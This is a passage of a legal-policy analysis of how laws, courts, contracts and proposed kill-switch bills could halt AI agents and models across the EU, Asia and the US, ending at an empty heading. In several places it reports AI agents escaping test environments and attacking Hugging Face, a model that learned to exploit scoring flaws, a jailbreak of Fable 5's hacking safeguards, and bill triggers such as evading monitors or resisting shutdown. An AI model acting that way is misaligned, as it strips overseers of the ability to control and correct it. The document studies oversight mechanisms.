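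Responsibility can also move to a company that is less able to act. If the retailer had put its own name on the agent, it would have become the provider and would have had to correct or disable the agent. The software firm would have had to cooperate and give reasonable technical access, but Perez notes that the Act ties this help mainly to certifying the system and does not mention stopping it.

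Under the July amendment, if the software firm had trained the model itself, the EU's AI Office, not the national authority, would supervise it. The AI Office has the same market powers and can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover. But a national authority that asks the AI Office to look into a case may wait four months to learn whether it will act.

An applicant can do much less than any of these companies. The retailer has to tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system, and a rejected applicant can ask for an explanation of the agent's role. The applicant can also complain to the authority, which only has to take the complaint into account. Nobody has to check that the agent has stopped. If it had queued 300 rejection emails for the evening, they could still go out even if all the required notices were sent on time.

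### Korea, Vietnam and China

Korea has the most direct power to order a stop. Under Article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency can ask a developer, provider or user to activate an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. The official doesn't first have to prove that anyone has broken a rule.

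The Korean law doesn't require anyone to build the shutdown function. The minister for science can publish standards for it and recommend that companies adopt them. A company that never adopted them might argue that it has good cause for not complying. Perez also doubts that a power shared among all central agencies would work in an emergency, since no particular agency has to prepare for one. The power wouldn't cover the hiring agent, which injures nobody physically, or an agent that deletes a company's records.

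Korea's Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to end a violation of its safety duties, but only after an investigation. The Act mentions emergency shutdown once, in a provision that funds research into how to implement such shutdowns.

Vietnam's Law on AI, in force since March 2026, divides responsibilities more clearly. Under Article 12, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident and notify the authorities. Deployers and users must record and report the incident and help with the repair. State agencies can require a suspension or recall "when necessary", and do not have to wait until the company has failed to act.

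Vietnamese officials can act earlier against systems that were already running when the law took effect. They can have one suspended if they determine that it poses a risk of serious harm, even if nothing has happened yet. This power lasts only for a transition period of a year, or 18 months in healthcare, education and finance, so it ends in 2027. It would be more useful if it were permanent, since officials who foresee a disaster should not have to wait for it to happen.

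China's AI laws aim mainly to control information. The 2023 measures on generative AI require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, then correct the system, for instance by training it further. Regulators can order the provider to suspend the service if it refuses to make corrections or the case is serious. They usually start with warnings and a deadline, which is too slow for an agent that is already doing damage.

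The measures on human-like AI services, in force since July 2026, go further. They require a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit the service's functions or stop it, and to keep the relevant records. Perez found no other law in the survey that specifies what to preserve when a system stops. The measures cover services that imitate human interaction, such as companion chatbots, so they probably don't apply to a purchasing agent.

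### Reports that don't stop anything

American states have mostly chosen to require incident reporting. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents". These include a loss of control that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless the deception occurs in a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could dispute whether that exception covers a case like the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test of hacking ability.

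| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Urgent cases | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The same | 10 days after a death, 2 days for widespread breaches or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | National authority or AI Office |
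| Must the recipient act? | No | No | Yes, within seven days |

New York's rules start on 1 January 2027. In both states, the 24-hour notice goes to an authority with jurisdiction, which may be the police. A developer that doesn't report faces a civil penalty.

A developer can comply fully with either law and leave the model running. Neither law gives the recipient of a report the power to interrupt the model, or ensures that the recipient has staff who could understand the report. If an official at California's Office of Emergency Services reads on day 15 that a model has been disabling its developer's monitoring, the official can call the company and ask what it is doing about it. If the company is doing nothing, the official needs some other law to take the matter further.

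The European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), a draft of its guidance on serious incidents, lists timely corrective action by authorities as one purpose of reporting. However, an agent can do a lot in seven days.

Reports are still useful because they can show that several companies' agents fail in the same way, which no single company would notice. But both states keep the reports out of public records and publish only yearly summaries, so another deployer of the same model might not hear about a fault for months.

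### Who judges that it is time to stop

Perez objects that these laws often let a company decide whether its own duty applies. The retailer must suspend its agent when it has "reason to consider" that there is a risk, and it makes that judgment itself. It also relies on the provider's instructions and cannot inspect the model.

This is a fair description of the first days of an incident, but a company can have "reason to consider" something it doesn't believe. If the retailer's own figures showed that the agent had rejected every applicant over 50, an authority could later find that the retailer had reason to act, whatever its managers thought. The prospect of such a finding gives an honest company grounds to check its figures, but it doesn't stop a careless company in time.

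Perez also goes a little too far in calling most of the outside triggers "compliance triggers", which require someone to have detected a breach. Article 82 of the EU Act lets an authority act against a high-risk system that complies with every rule but still endangers people's health, safety or rights. This power is slow because the authority must complete an evaluation first, but it doesn't depend on the company's opinion.

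There are good reasons to let whoever runs an agent (its deployer) decide first whether to stop it. The deployer usually sees the harm first. Perez acknowledges that banks, hospitals and airlines encounter failures before the model's provider does. The deployer also knows what else depends on the agent, and can stop it without stopping other deployers' agents. To match this, a regulator would need staff on call for thousands of companies, and officials who fear blame for a disaster may stop more than they need to. The US order of June 2026 was aimed at foreign users but cut everyone off from two of Anthropic's models.

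But the company also loses money when the agent stops. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's on-call staff had better information than any official, and they let the hacking test continue. Airlines also make the first decision about whether an aircraft is fit to fly, but they employ their own engineers, must report dangerous occurrences, and answer to investigators independent of both the airline and the manufacturer. Deployers of AI have little of this, so the argument for giving them the first decision is a much weaker argument for giving them the final one.

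Perez suggests three changes to the EU rules that would leave the first decision with deployers. Deployers would get the provider's test records, reports of serious incidents would go to the provider and the authority at the same time, and the authority would have to evaluate a system and give a reasoned decision by a deadline when a deployer gave it credible evidence. The last change seems the most valuable, because Article 79 sets a deadline for the company's repairs but not for the authority's evaluation.

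Perez's complaint about restarting is more convincing. If the retailer suspends its hiring agent, Article 26(5) doesn't specify when it may switch the agent back on. The sensible reading is that it may do so once it no longer has reason to see a risk, which again it judges for itself. The AI Office can make a company's promises binding, including any conditions for resuming, but it doesn't have to ask for such conditions. This is tolerable for most agents, since requiring a licence to restart a purchasing agent would be absurd. But if an agent has already caused a serious incident, the authority should at least see the evidence that the repair works.

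### What developers promise

Where the law doesn't require a developer to stop a dangerous model, the developer's own safety policy could still commit it to doing so. But the policies that Perez examined mostly concern decisions made before release.

| Policy | What the developer may halt or delay | A model already running |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Development and deployment, in two of three scenarios about competitors | Not covered |
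| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | Deployment, if the remaining risk is unacceptable | Not covered |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Further development, at a "Critical" level of capability, until safeguards are specified | Not covered |
| Microsoft, Responsible AI Standard 2 (2022) | Use of a system that proves unfit for its purpose | Discontinuing it is one of three options |

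Microsoft's standard comes closest. It requires developers to make sure the people overseeing a system can understand when and how to interrupt it, and to describe how to roll it back or turn features off and how long this takes. But it assumes a way to stop the system exists and does not require anyone to build one.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models goes further than any of the four. Developers that sign it agree to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if its systemic risks, including the risk of people losing the ability to shut it down, are not acceptable. The developer decides what is acceptable, and that may become harder. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems could eventually do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment, and might be capable of hiding evidence. Anthropic's response is to demand very high standards of evidence, which Perez considers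 a poor defence against a system that can falsify the evidence.

A gap in a policy means that the developer hasn't said in advance what would make it stop a running model, though it may still be able to stop one, as Anthropic's withdrawal in June showed. "Halting" can also cover only part of the work on a model. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the Critical level for hacking. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments, but kept developing it.

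Developers sometimes do more than their policies would lead outsiders to expect. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had delayed its work twice that year. In February it rolled back the training of a model that had learned to exploit flaws in its scoring, and in April it froze some of its training environments. It announced neither delay at the time, so customers and regulators could not ask what had gone wrong or whether Anthropic had fixed the problem before resuming work.

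## Stopping agents through courts, contracts and export controls

No US AI law lets the government order a developer to withdraw a model. In June 2026 it used export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad, to make a developer withdraw one. Courts and companies can also stop an agent with laws and contracts that weren't written for AI.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

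Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised the matter with the White House.

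Accounts of the next day differ. In NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, officials say they spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. One called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the administration first contacted the company on Friday. Another source, quoted in Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*, said Anthropic was suddenly given 90 minutes to remove the model. The order arrived at 5:21 that afternoon, so the company had about a day at most to argue its case.

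Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's order required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use two of its models, even inside the United States. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

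Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic said it had seen the bypass reveal only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a bypass. It also argued that no developer can yet block every such bypass, so applying the same standard to all developers would essentially halt new releases. Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, but wanted a statute to set out a fair and transparent process for using it.

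Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the danger, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter backing its technical argument. Anthropic later reported that every other model it tested, including the less capable Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

The government may have had another reason to hurry. Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China of already using the bypass, but it was unclear what evidence they had. Anthropic disputed this and said officials had never raised it.

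#### How access returned

On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 (Mayer Brown, 2026). About 100 organisations regained access, according to reports cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day, 19 days after the order.

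By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to warn it promptly about significant bypasses.

#### A blunt instrument

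The order caused everyone to lose access to two models, although the repair was a filter aimed at one technique. American organisations that used Mythos 5 to defend critical infrastructure lost it for two weeks because of a weakness in a different product's safeguards. However, a narrower order might not have worked. A foreign spy can lie about their nationality, so cutting off every user was probably more effective than the ban on foreigners that Lutnick ordered.

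Anthropic's other models stayed available, so a deployer with a backup ready could switch its agent to one of them. An attacker could have done the same, because those models could find the same vulnerabilities.

The legal basis was doubtful too. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. Under the regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can be an export, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Fable users send prompts and get answers, but they never see the model's weights or source code. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

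The government's best reply is that a foreign laboratory can distill a model by asking it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. Still, the same regulations exclude finished software from the rule on releases inside the United States, even though a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein (2026) was more sympathetic to the government in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calling the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

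A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. The department withdrew the controls a week later, which made a ruling on them less likely. Congress has also exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the usual law on challenging federal agencies, so challengers are left mainly with arguments that officials exceeded their powers or breached the Constitution.

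The letter also received little review inside the government. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that no other agency had to approve it, according to S&P Global (2026). The departments of State, Defense and Energy normally review applications for export licences. Kessler said the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", but would not confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns.

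### What an injunction requires

A judge can order an agent's developer or deployer to stop it, but somebody has to bring a case first. That person needs a legal claim of their own, such as breach of contract or damage to their property. In the American federal courts, they can then ask for a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the court decides the case. They have to persuade the judge that:

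- they will probably win
- they will probably suffer harm in the meantime that money cannot repair
- this harm outweighs the burden on the other side
- the order would serve the public interest

The second condition would defeat many complaints about agents. A supplier that had shipped gloves to the wholesaler by mistake could get its money back later, so a judge would have little reason to hurry. The case for acting quickly would be much stronger if an agent were publishing patients' records.

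The judge usually also requires the person seeking the injunction to put up money to compensate the defendant if the injunction turns out to be wrong. This sensibly discourages false alarms, though a victim without much money may struggle to raise the sum. Anthropic's customers had no such guarantee of compensation in June.

### Twenty-six years of unwanted visitors

Website owners have long asked courts to keep out automated visitors, and those cases are the nearest precedents for agents. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a company's software was visiting eBay about 100,000 times a day to collect auction listings. Although these visits were at most about 1.5% of eBay's traffic, the judge treated them as a trespass on eBay's computers and ordered the company to stop, partly because other companies might do the same if the court allowed it.

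The California Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Hamidi, a former employee, had sent emails criticising the company to thousands of Intel staff. The emails distracted people but did not damage or slow Intel's computers, so the court found no trespass. An agent that overloads a website is therefore easier to stop with a trespass claim than one that does harm with a few ordinary requests.

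An injunction can also protect software from being blocked. In 2017 LinkedIn tried to stop a company, hiQ, from collecting data from its members' public profiles, and hiQ won a preliminary injunction that required LinkedIn to allow it access. An appeals court upheld the injunction in 2019 and again in 2022, finding it doubtful that collecting public data broke the federal anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. LinkedIn eventually won on contract grounds, after the trial court found that hiQ had breached the site's user agreement. In December 2022 hiQ accepted a permanent ban, more than five years after LinkedIn first told it to stop.

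#### Amazon's case against Perplexity

In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over an assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser that can shop on Amazon using the customer's own account. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the store, and it sued partly because the assistant did not identify itself as an agent.

The district court granted a preliminary injunction on 9 March 2026 (Cooley, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*). It thought Amazon would probably win under the anti-hacking law, whether or not customers had allowed the assistant into their accounts. The injunction took four months to obtain, and in that time an agent placing an order every 20 seconds could have placed more than half a million. The appeals court paused the injunction about a week after it was granted (Weld, 2026, *9th Circ. Pauses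 Ban On Perplexity Bot's Amazon Shopping*).

On 4 August the appeals court threw the injunction out. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* describes how the result depended on the way Comet works:

1. Comet runs on the customer's computer and opens Amazon's site there.
2. The assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back instructions for navigating the site.
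4. The browser on the customer's computer carries them out.

Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The court concluded that the customer was the one accessing Amazon's computers, and that the assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges worried that if Amazon were right, ordinary people could face criminal charges for using an agent. They also thought the injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

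The Ninth Circuit's ruling is narrow. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, stresses that the court did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, and that Amazon can still set terms of service for its customers. The court's reasoning may not protect an agent that browses from its developer's own servers.

Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider, but the ruling still stood after 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint. On 1 December a judge dismissed parts of it but allowed the claims about iPhones and iPads to continue (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026). Almost thirteen months after suing, Amazon had not won a lasting order against the agent.

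### Closing the account

On the evening of 20 September, Amazon began blocking Muse, an assistant that Meta had launched twelve days earlier. Shoppers who sent Muse to the store saw a message that continued access by an unauthorised agent violated the Conditions of Use. Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from Muse. Amazon complained that the agent did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent could not see passwords or payment methods.

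Many websites publish a file called robots.txt, which names automated visitors and lists what they should stay away from. Amazon uses its file to refuse 99 agents completely. It could not list Meta's Muse because Meta had published no name for Amazon to use there, according to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026). Software can also ignore the file.

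Amazon's Conditions of Use are a contract with the shopper, and Meta is not a party to them. If Amazon sued to enforce them, the obvious defendant would be a shopper who had used an agent. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman worries that people could face serious legal trouble for breaking terms they had never checked. He also understands why a company that has clearly refused an agent would expect the law to support it.

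A model developer or cloud host can close an account just as quickly, and the customer may have little recourse. In January 2021 Amazon's cloud division suspended Parler, a social network, with little more than a day's notice, over posts that encouraged violence. Parler sued, arguing that its contract gave it 30 days to fix a breach. Ten days later a judge refused to make Amazon restore the service, noting that another clause allowed immediate suspension. Parler came back online the next month with a different host.

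The main advantage of suspending an account under a contract is speed. The supplier that receives the wholesaler's mistaken orders can do so without proving anything to anyone. But a host can also shut down a harmless agent on a weak suspicion, and a shop can exclude a competitor's agent and call it a security measure. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to give reasons when they suspend an account for breaking their terms, and all but the smallest online platforms must also handle complaints. Elsewhere, the contract is often the customer's only protection, so the wholesaler should negotiate for a contact who can reverse a mistake at any hour and for continued access to its own records during a suspension.

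### Emergency orders against botnets

An injunction takes months partly because the judge hears both sides. If that is too slow, an American federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order, sometimes without telling the other side first. The person requesting the order must give specific facts showing immediate harm that money could not repair. An order made without notice lasts at most 14 days unless the judge extends it or the other side agrees to more time.

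Microsoft and the US government have used court orders against botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers that take commands from a criminal's servers. In February 2010 Microsoft sued the unknown operators of the Waledac botnet as "John Does". The judge kept the case secret at first because a warning would have let the operators move their servers. The court ordered the company that ran the .com registry to disable 277 internet addresses that the operators used to send commands.

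The government went further against the Coreflood botnet in April 2011. A court let it replace the criminals' servers with its own, which responded to requests from infected computers with a command to stop the malicious program. The program restarted whenever the computer did, but it then contacted the servers again and received another stop command. In a little over a week, daily requests from infected American computers fell from nearly 800,000 to under 100,000.

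A court could similarly order a host to freeze the servers of a group of harmful agents, a developer to close their accounts and a registry to disable the address of their message board, all before the agents' operator heard of the case. The victim would not need to know who the operator was, but it would need to know which companies to name. Microsoft spent months investigating Waledac before it went to court, and Hugging Face took nine days just to learn whose agents had broken in.

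Agents could also be harder to contain than a botnet. A hijacked computer that loses contact with its command server usually waits, but an agent can look for another route. An agent that runs an open-weight model on its operator's machine may not need an outside server.

Hearing only one side also leads to mistakes. In June 2014 a court gave Microsoft control of internet addresses belonging to No-IP, a company whose free service criminals were using. Microsoft meant to block only the criminals, but its systems failed and millions of legitimate addresses stopped working. It returned control within days.

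### Deleting a model

A regulator can also make a company destroy a model. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, used its customers' photos to develop facial recognition. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had misled customers about this use and about whether it deleted their photos when they closed their accounts. A settlement that became final in May 2021 required Everalbum to delete the photos of customers who had closed their accounts, and the models and algorithms it had developed with customers' photos.

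Deletion removes the model from every service the company runs, so nobody can quietly switch it back on. But Everalbum introduced its facial recognition feature in 2017, and the order came four years later, after the company had closed the app. A remedy that slow hardly counts as an agent intervention, except that it prevents any harm the model would have done later. Deletion also doesn't affect copies that other people hold.

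### A lawsuit against development

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. They are suing under California's law against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

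The suit tries to regulate an industry through a court and targets what the companies build next, so even a complete victory would leave today's agents running. The nonprofits also face an early obstacle, because private plaintiffs under this California law must show that the practice has already cost them money or property. Someone whose files an agent had deleted could meet that requirement more easily, and could ask for an order against that agent.

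### Choosing a route

| Route | Time to take effect | Evidence needed | What it reaches | Chance of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing an account | Minutes to hours | Whatever the contract requires, often little | One customer on one service | A complaint to the company, or a slow lawsuit |
| Export-control order | Hours | An official's view that there is a security risk | In June, every user of two models | No hearing beforehand, and limited grounds for a challenge |
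| Emergency court order | Days, after the investigation | Specific facts showing immediate, irreparable harm | The servers, accounts and addresses it names | A judge beforehand, and both sides soon afterwards |
| Preliminary injunction | Months | A probable win and irreparable harm | The defendant and anyone knowingly helping it | A hearing beforehand and an appeal afterwards |
| Model-deletion order | Years | A proven breach, or a settlement | The company's copies of the model | A full case, unless the company settles |

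When a single agent is faulty, closing its account is nearly always the right first step, because the supplier or host can do it immediately and reopen the account if closing it was a mistake. Going to court is useful when the company that could stop the agent refuses to, or when several companies have to act at once.

The emergency court order has the best safeguard against a mistaken stop, an expiry date. If the Commerce Department's order of 12 June had had one too, it would have lapsed on 26 June unless officials persuaded a judge to extend it. Fable 5's users would then have either regained access to the model or been given a judge's reasons for keeping it offline, instead of waiting for the department and Anthropic to reach an agreement in private.

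## Proposed government powers to order a shutdown

Several proposals would let American officials order a developer to take a dangerous model offline without relying on export rules, which the Commerce Department used in June. Others would make developers build a shutdown switch but let them decide when to use it.

Two years earlier, California nearly adopted Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they started training one. A full shutdown meant ending the model's training and the operation of every copy the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded. Developers would have had to write down in advance when they would shut a model down, but no official could have forced a shutdown without going to court.

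Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’* quotes him calling it "well-intentioned" but not the "best approach to protecting the public". He mainly objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for something risky.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that combines a duty to build controls with a federal power to order their use. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), numbered H.R. 9917, covers a company that meets three conditions:

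- It operates an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices.
- It offers the system to others, for example as a hosted service.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year.

The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year. The current definitions would cover the developer whose model runs the wholesaler's purchasing agent, but not the wholesaler or its supplier. An order could therefore cut off the model while the midnight script and the accepted orders went ahead.

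A covered company would have to be able to stop the system from producing output, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu also lists throttling, or slowing the system down, as a requirement. Under the bill's text, however, the department would only have to consider requiring milder measures, such as throttling, disabling one capability, or moving dependent services to a backup.

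The department could give an order only after a "covered incident", which means any of the following:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
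- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions and gaining access to its own weights without permission.

An order would then work like this:

1. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the department's cybersecurity agency, consults the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and determines that an incident has occurred.
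2. The Secretary orders the company to take action proportionate to the incident.
3. The company complies as soon as practicable, preserves the model's weights and operating records, warns affected users where it can, and confirms that it has obeyed.
4. The department checks this, by inspection if necessary, and reports to Congress.
5. The company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but must keep obeying in the meantime. If the department does not answer within five days, the request fails.
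6. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of the order.

Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* stresses that the company would carry out the order itself. The department would have no access to the company's servers and no way to trigger a shutdown directly.

Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. A company just over the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so it could hardly afford to refuse. A developer earning $50 billion a year, or $137 million a day, could afford to disobey for a while, although the department could also ask the Attorney General to sue.

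#### Two incidents it might not have covered

This bill would probably not have allowed the June order to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Researchers had gotten a model to reveal software flaws, but nobody had died and the model had not escaped anyone's control. However, the bill leaves the export rules as they are, so the Commerce Department could have issued the same order under those rules. Congress would also have to restrict the older export power for the new procedure to protect anyone.

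The bill might also have missed the attack on Hugging Face, because it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The government could argue that the attack was not red-teaming, since the bill defines that as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and a company could dispute what that means while its agents kept running. Limiting the exclusion to tests that stay inside their controlled environment would fix this. DW makes the related point that a kill switch in released products would not stop a model still in testing, like OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

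### Other bills in Congress

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed an AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in advanced models sold in the United States. The company would decide when to use it. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Rand Paul of Kentucky did so. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul wanted a bipartisan committee to study the subject first, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. The Senate has never voted on the bill itself. Feldgoise and colleagues also list a House kill-switch bill from Representative Tom Kean.

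The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, is for organisations that may not know which agents are on their networks. An employee might have switched one on, or it might have come with a supplier's software. The bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write standards for finding agents, verifying who built them, monitoring them and cutting off their access. Gottheimer's comparison in IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) to putting "a driver's license on every AI agent" overstates the bill, because drivers must have a licence and NIST's standards are normally voluntary. Still, a hospital that could list its agents and revoke their access could often stop one sooner than any government department.

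Broader bills would regulate how companies develop and release advanced models. The Frontier Act, introduced in July, would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security and let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A revised version and two rival proposals would all let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

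### California tries again

On 18 September 2026, two years after the veto, Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). It gave a state agency until 16 November to report on whether it would be feasible and effective to amend the law to require a kill switch, with an independent organisation continually verifying that the switch worked. The order did not itself require a kill switch, although headlines suggested it did. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) attributes the governor's change of course to growing public alarm after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic left their testing environments and attacked other organisations.

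The agency met its deadline with *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report written with advice from four outside experts. Newsom presented it two days later. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, state officials could order a model halted if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of humans losing control. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and withdraw the order once the immediate danger passed. The state's emergency office would then investigate and update its guidance.

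The developer would normally act first. The state would step in only if the developer could not or would not contain the danger, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. Developers would plan with their cloud providers how to stop training, disable agents and restrict access. Independent testers would check regularly that a model could not resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers.

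These are only recommendations, and California's legislature does not return until 7 December. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law". Anthropic welcomed the report's attention to independent evaluation but did not mention the shutdown power in its published comments.

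| Proposal | Who decides to stop | When | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Developer | Under conditions it sets in advance | Vetoed in 2024 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Developer, or the Secretary of Homeland Security | After a covered incident | Not passed |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Developer | When the developer chooses | Not passed |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Organisation whose network the agent is on | When the organisation chooses | Not passed |
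| Frontier Act | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Not passed |
| California's recommendations | Developer first, then the state | Imminent catastrophe or serious risk of lost control | No bill yet |

The federal bills have little time left to pass. PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists the bill of that name as in committee, and the House was due to be away from mid-September until after the November elections. Any bill that has not passed both chambers when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

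### Speed and self-interest

Supporters correctly argue that an agent can do serious damage long before a court acts. That is a better argument for having a switch than for letting an official order its use, because the official has to find out about the danger first. The AI Kill Switch Act gives a company 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents spent two and a half days inside its systems. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents with the attack, so a report filed at the deadline would have reached the department on about day 24.

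California's report would cut the usual deadline to 48 hours, and to 24 hours for an imminent catastrophe. The shorter deadlines would help with dangers that last for days, but not with an attack that ends before the developer notices it.

The stronger argument is that the developer may know about the danger and still prefer to keep the model running. Suppose a model earns its developer $10 million a day but has a 10% chance of causing $1 billion of damage in the next week. Stopping it for the week would cost the developer $70 million and prevent an expected loss of $100 million. But if the developer expects to pay for only a fifth of any damage, its own expected loss is $20 million, so it expects to make more money by leaving the model running.

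A developer also risks losing customers to competitors who don't stop. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in September, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed. President Trump dismissed the calls. Companies willing to slow down together may still refuse to do so alone. Kennedy's bill would not change this because it leaves the decision to each company.

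### Triggers that are too easy to meet

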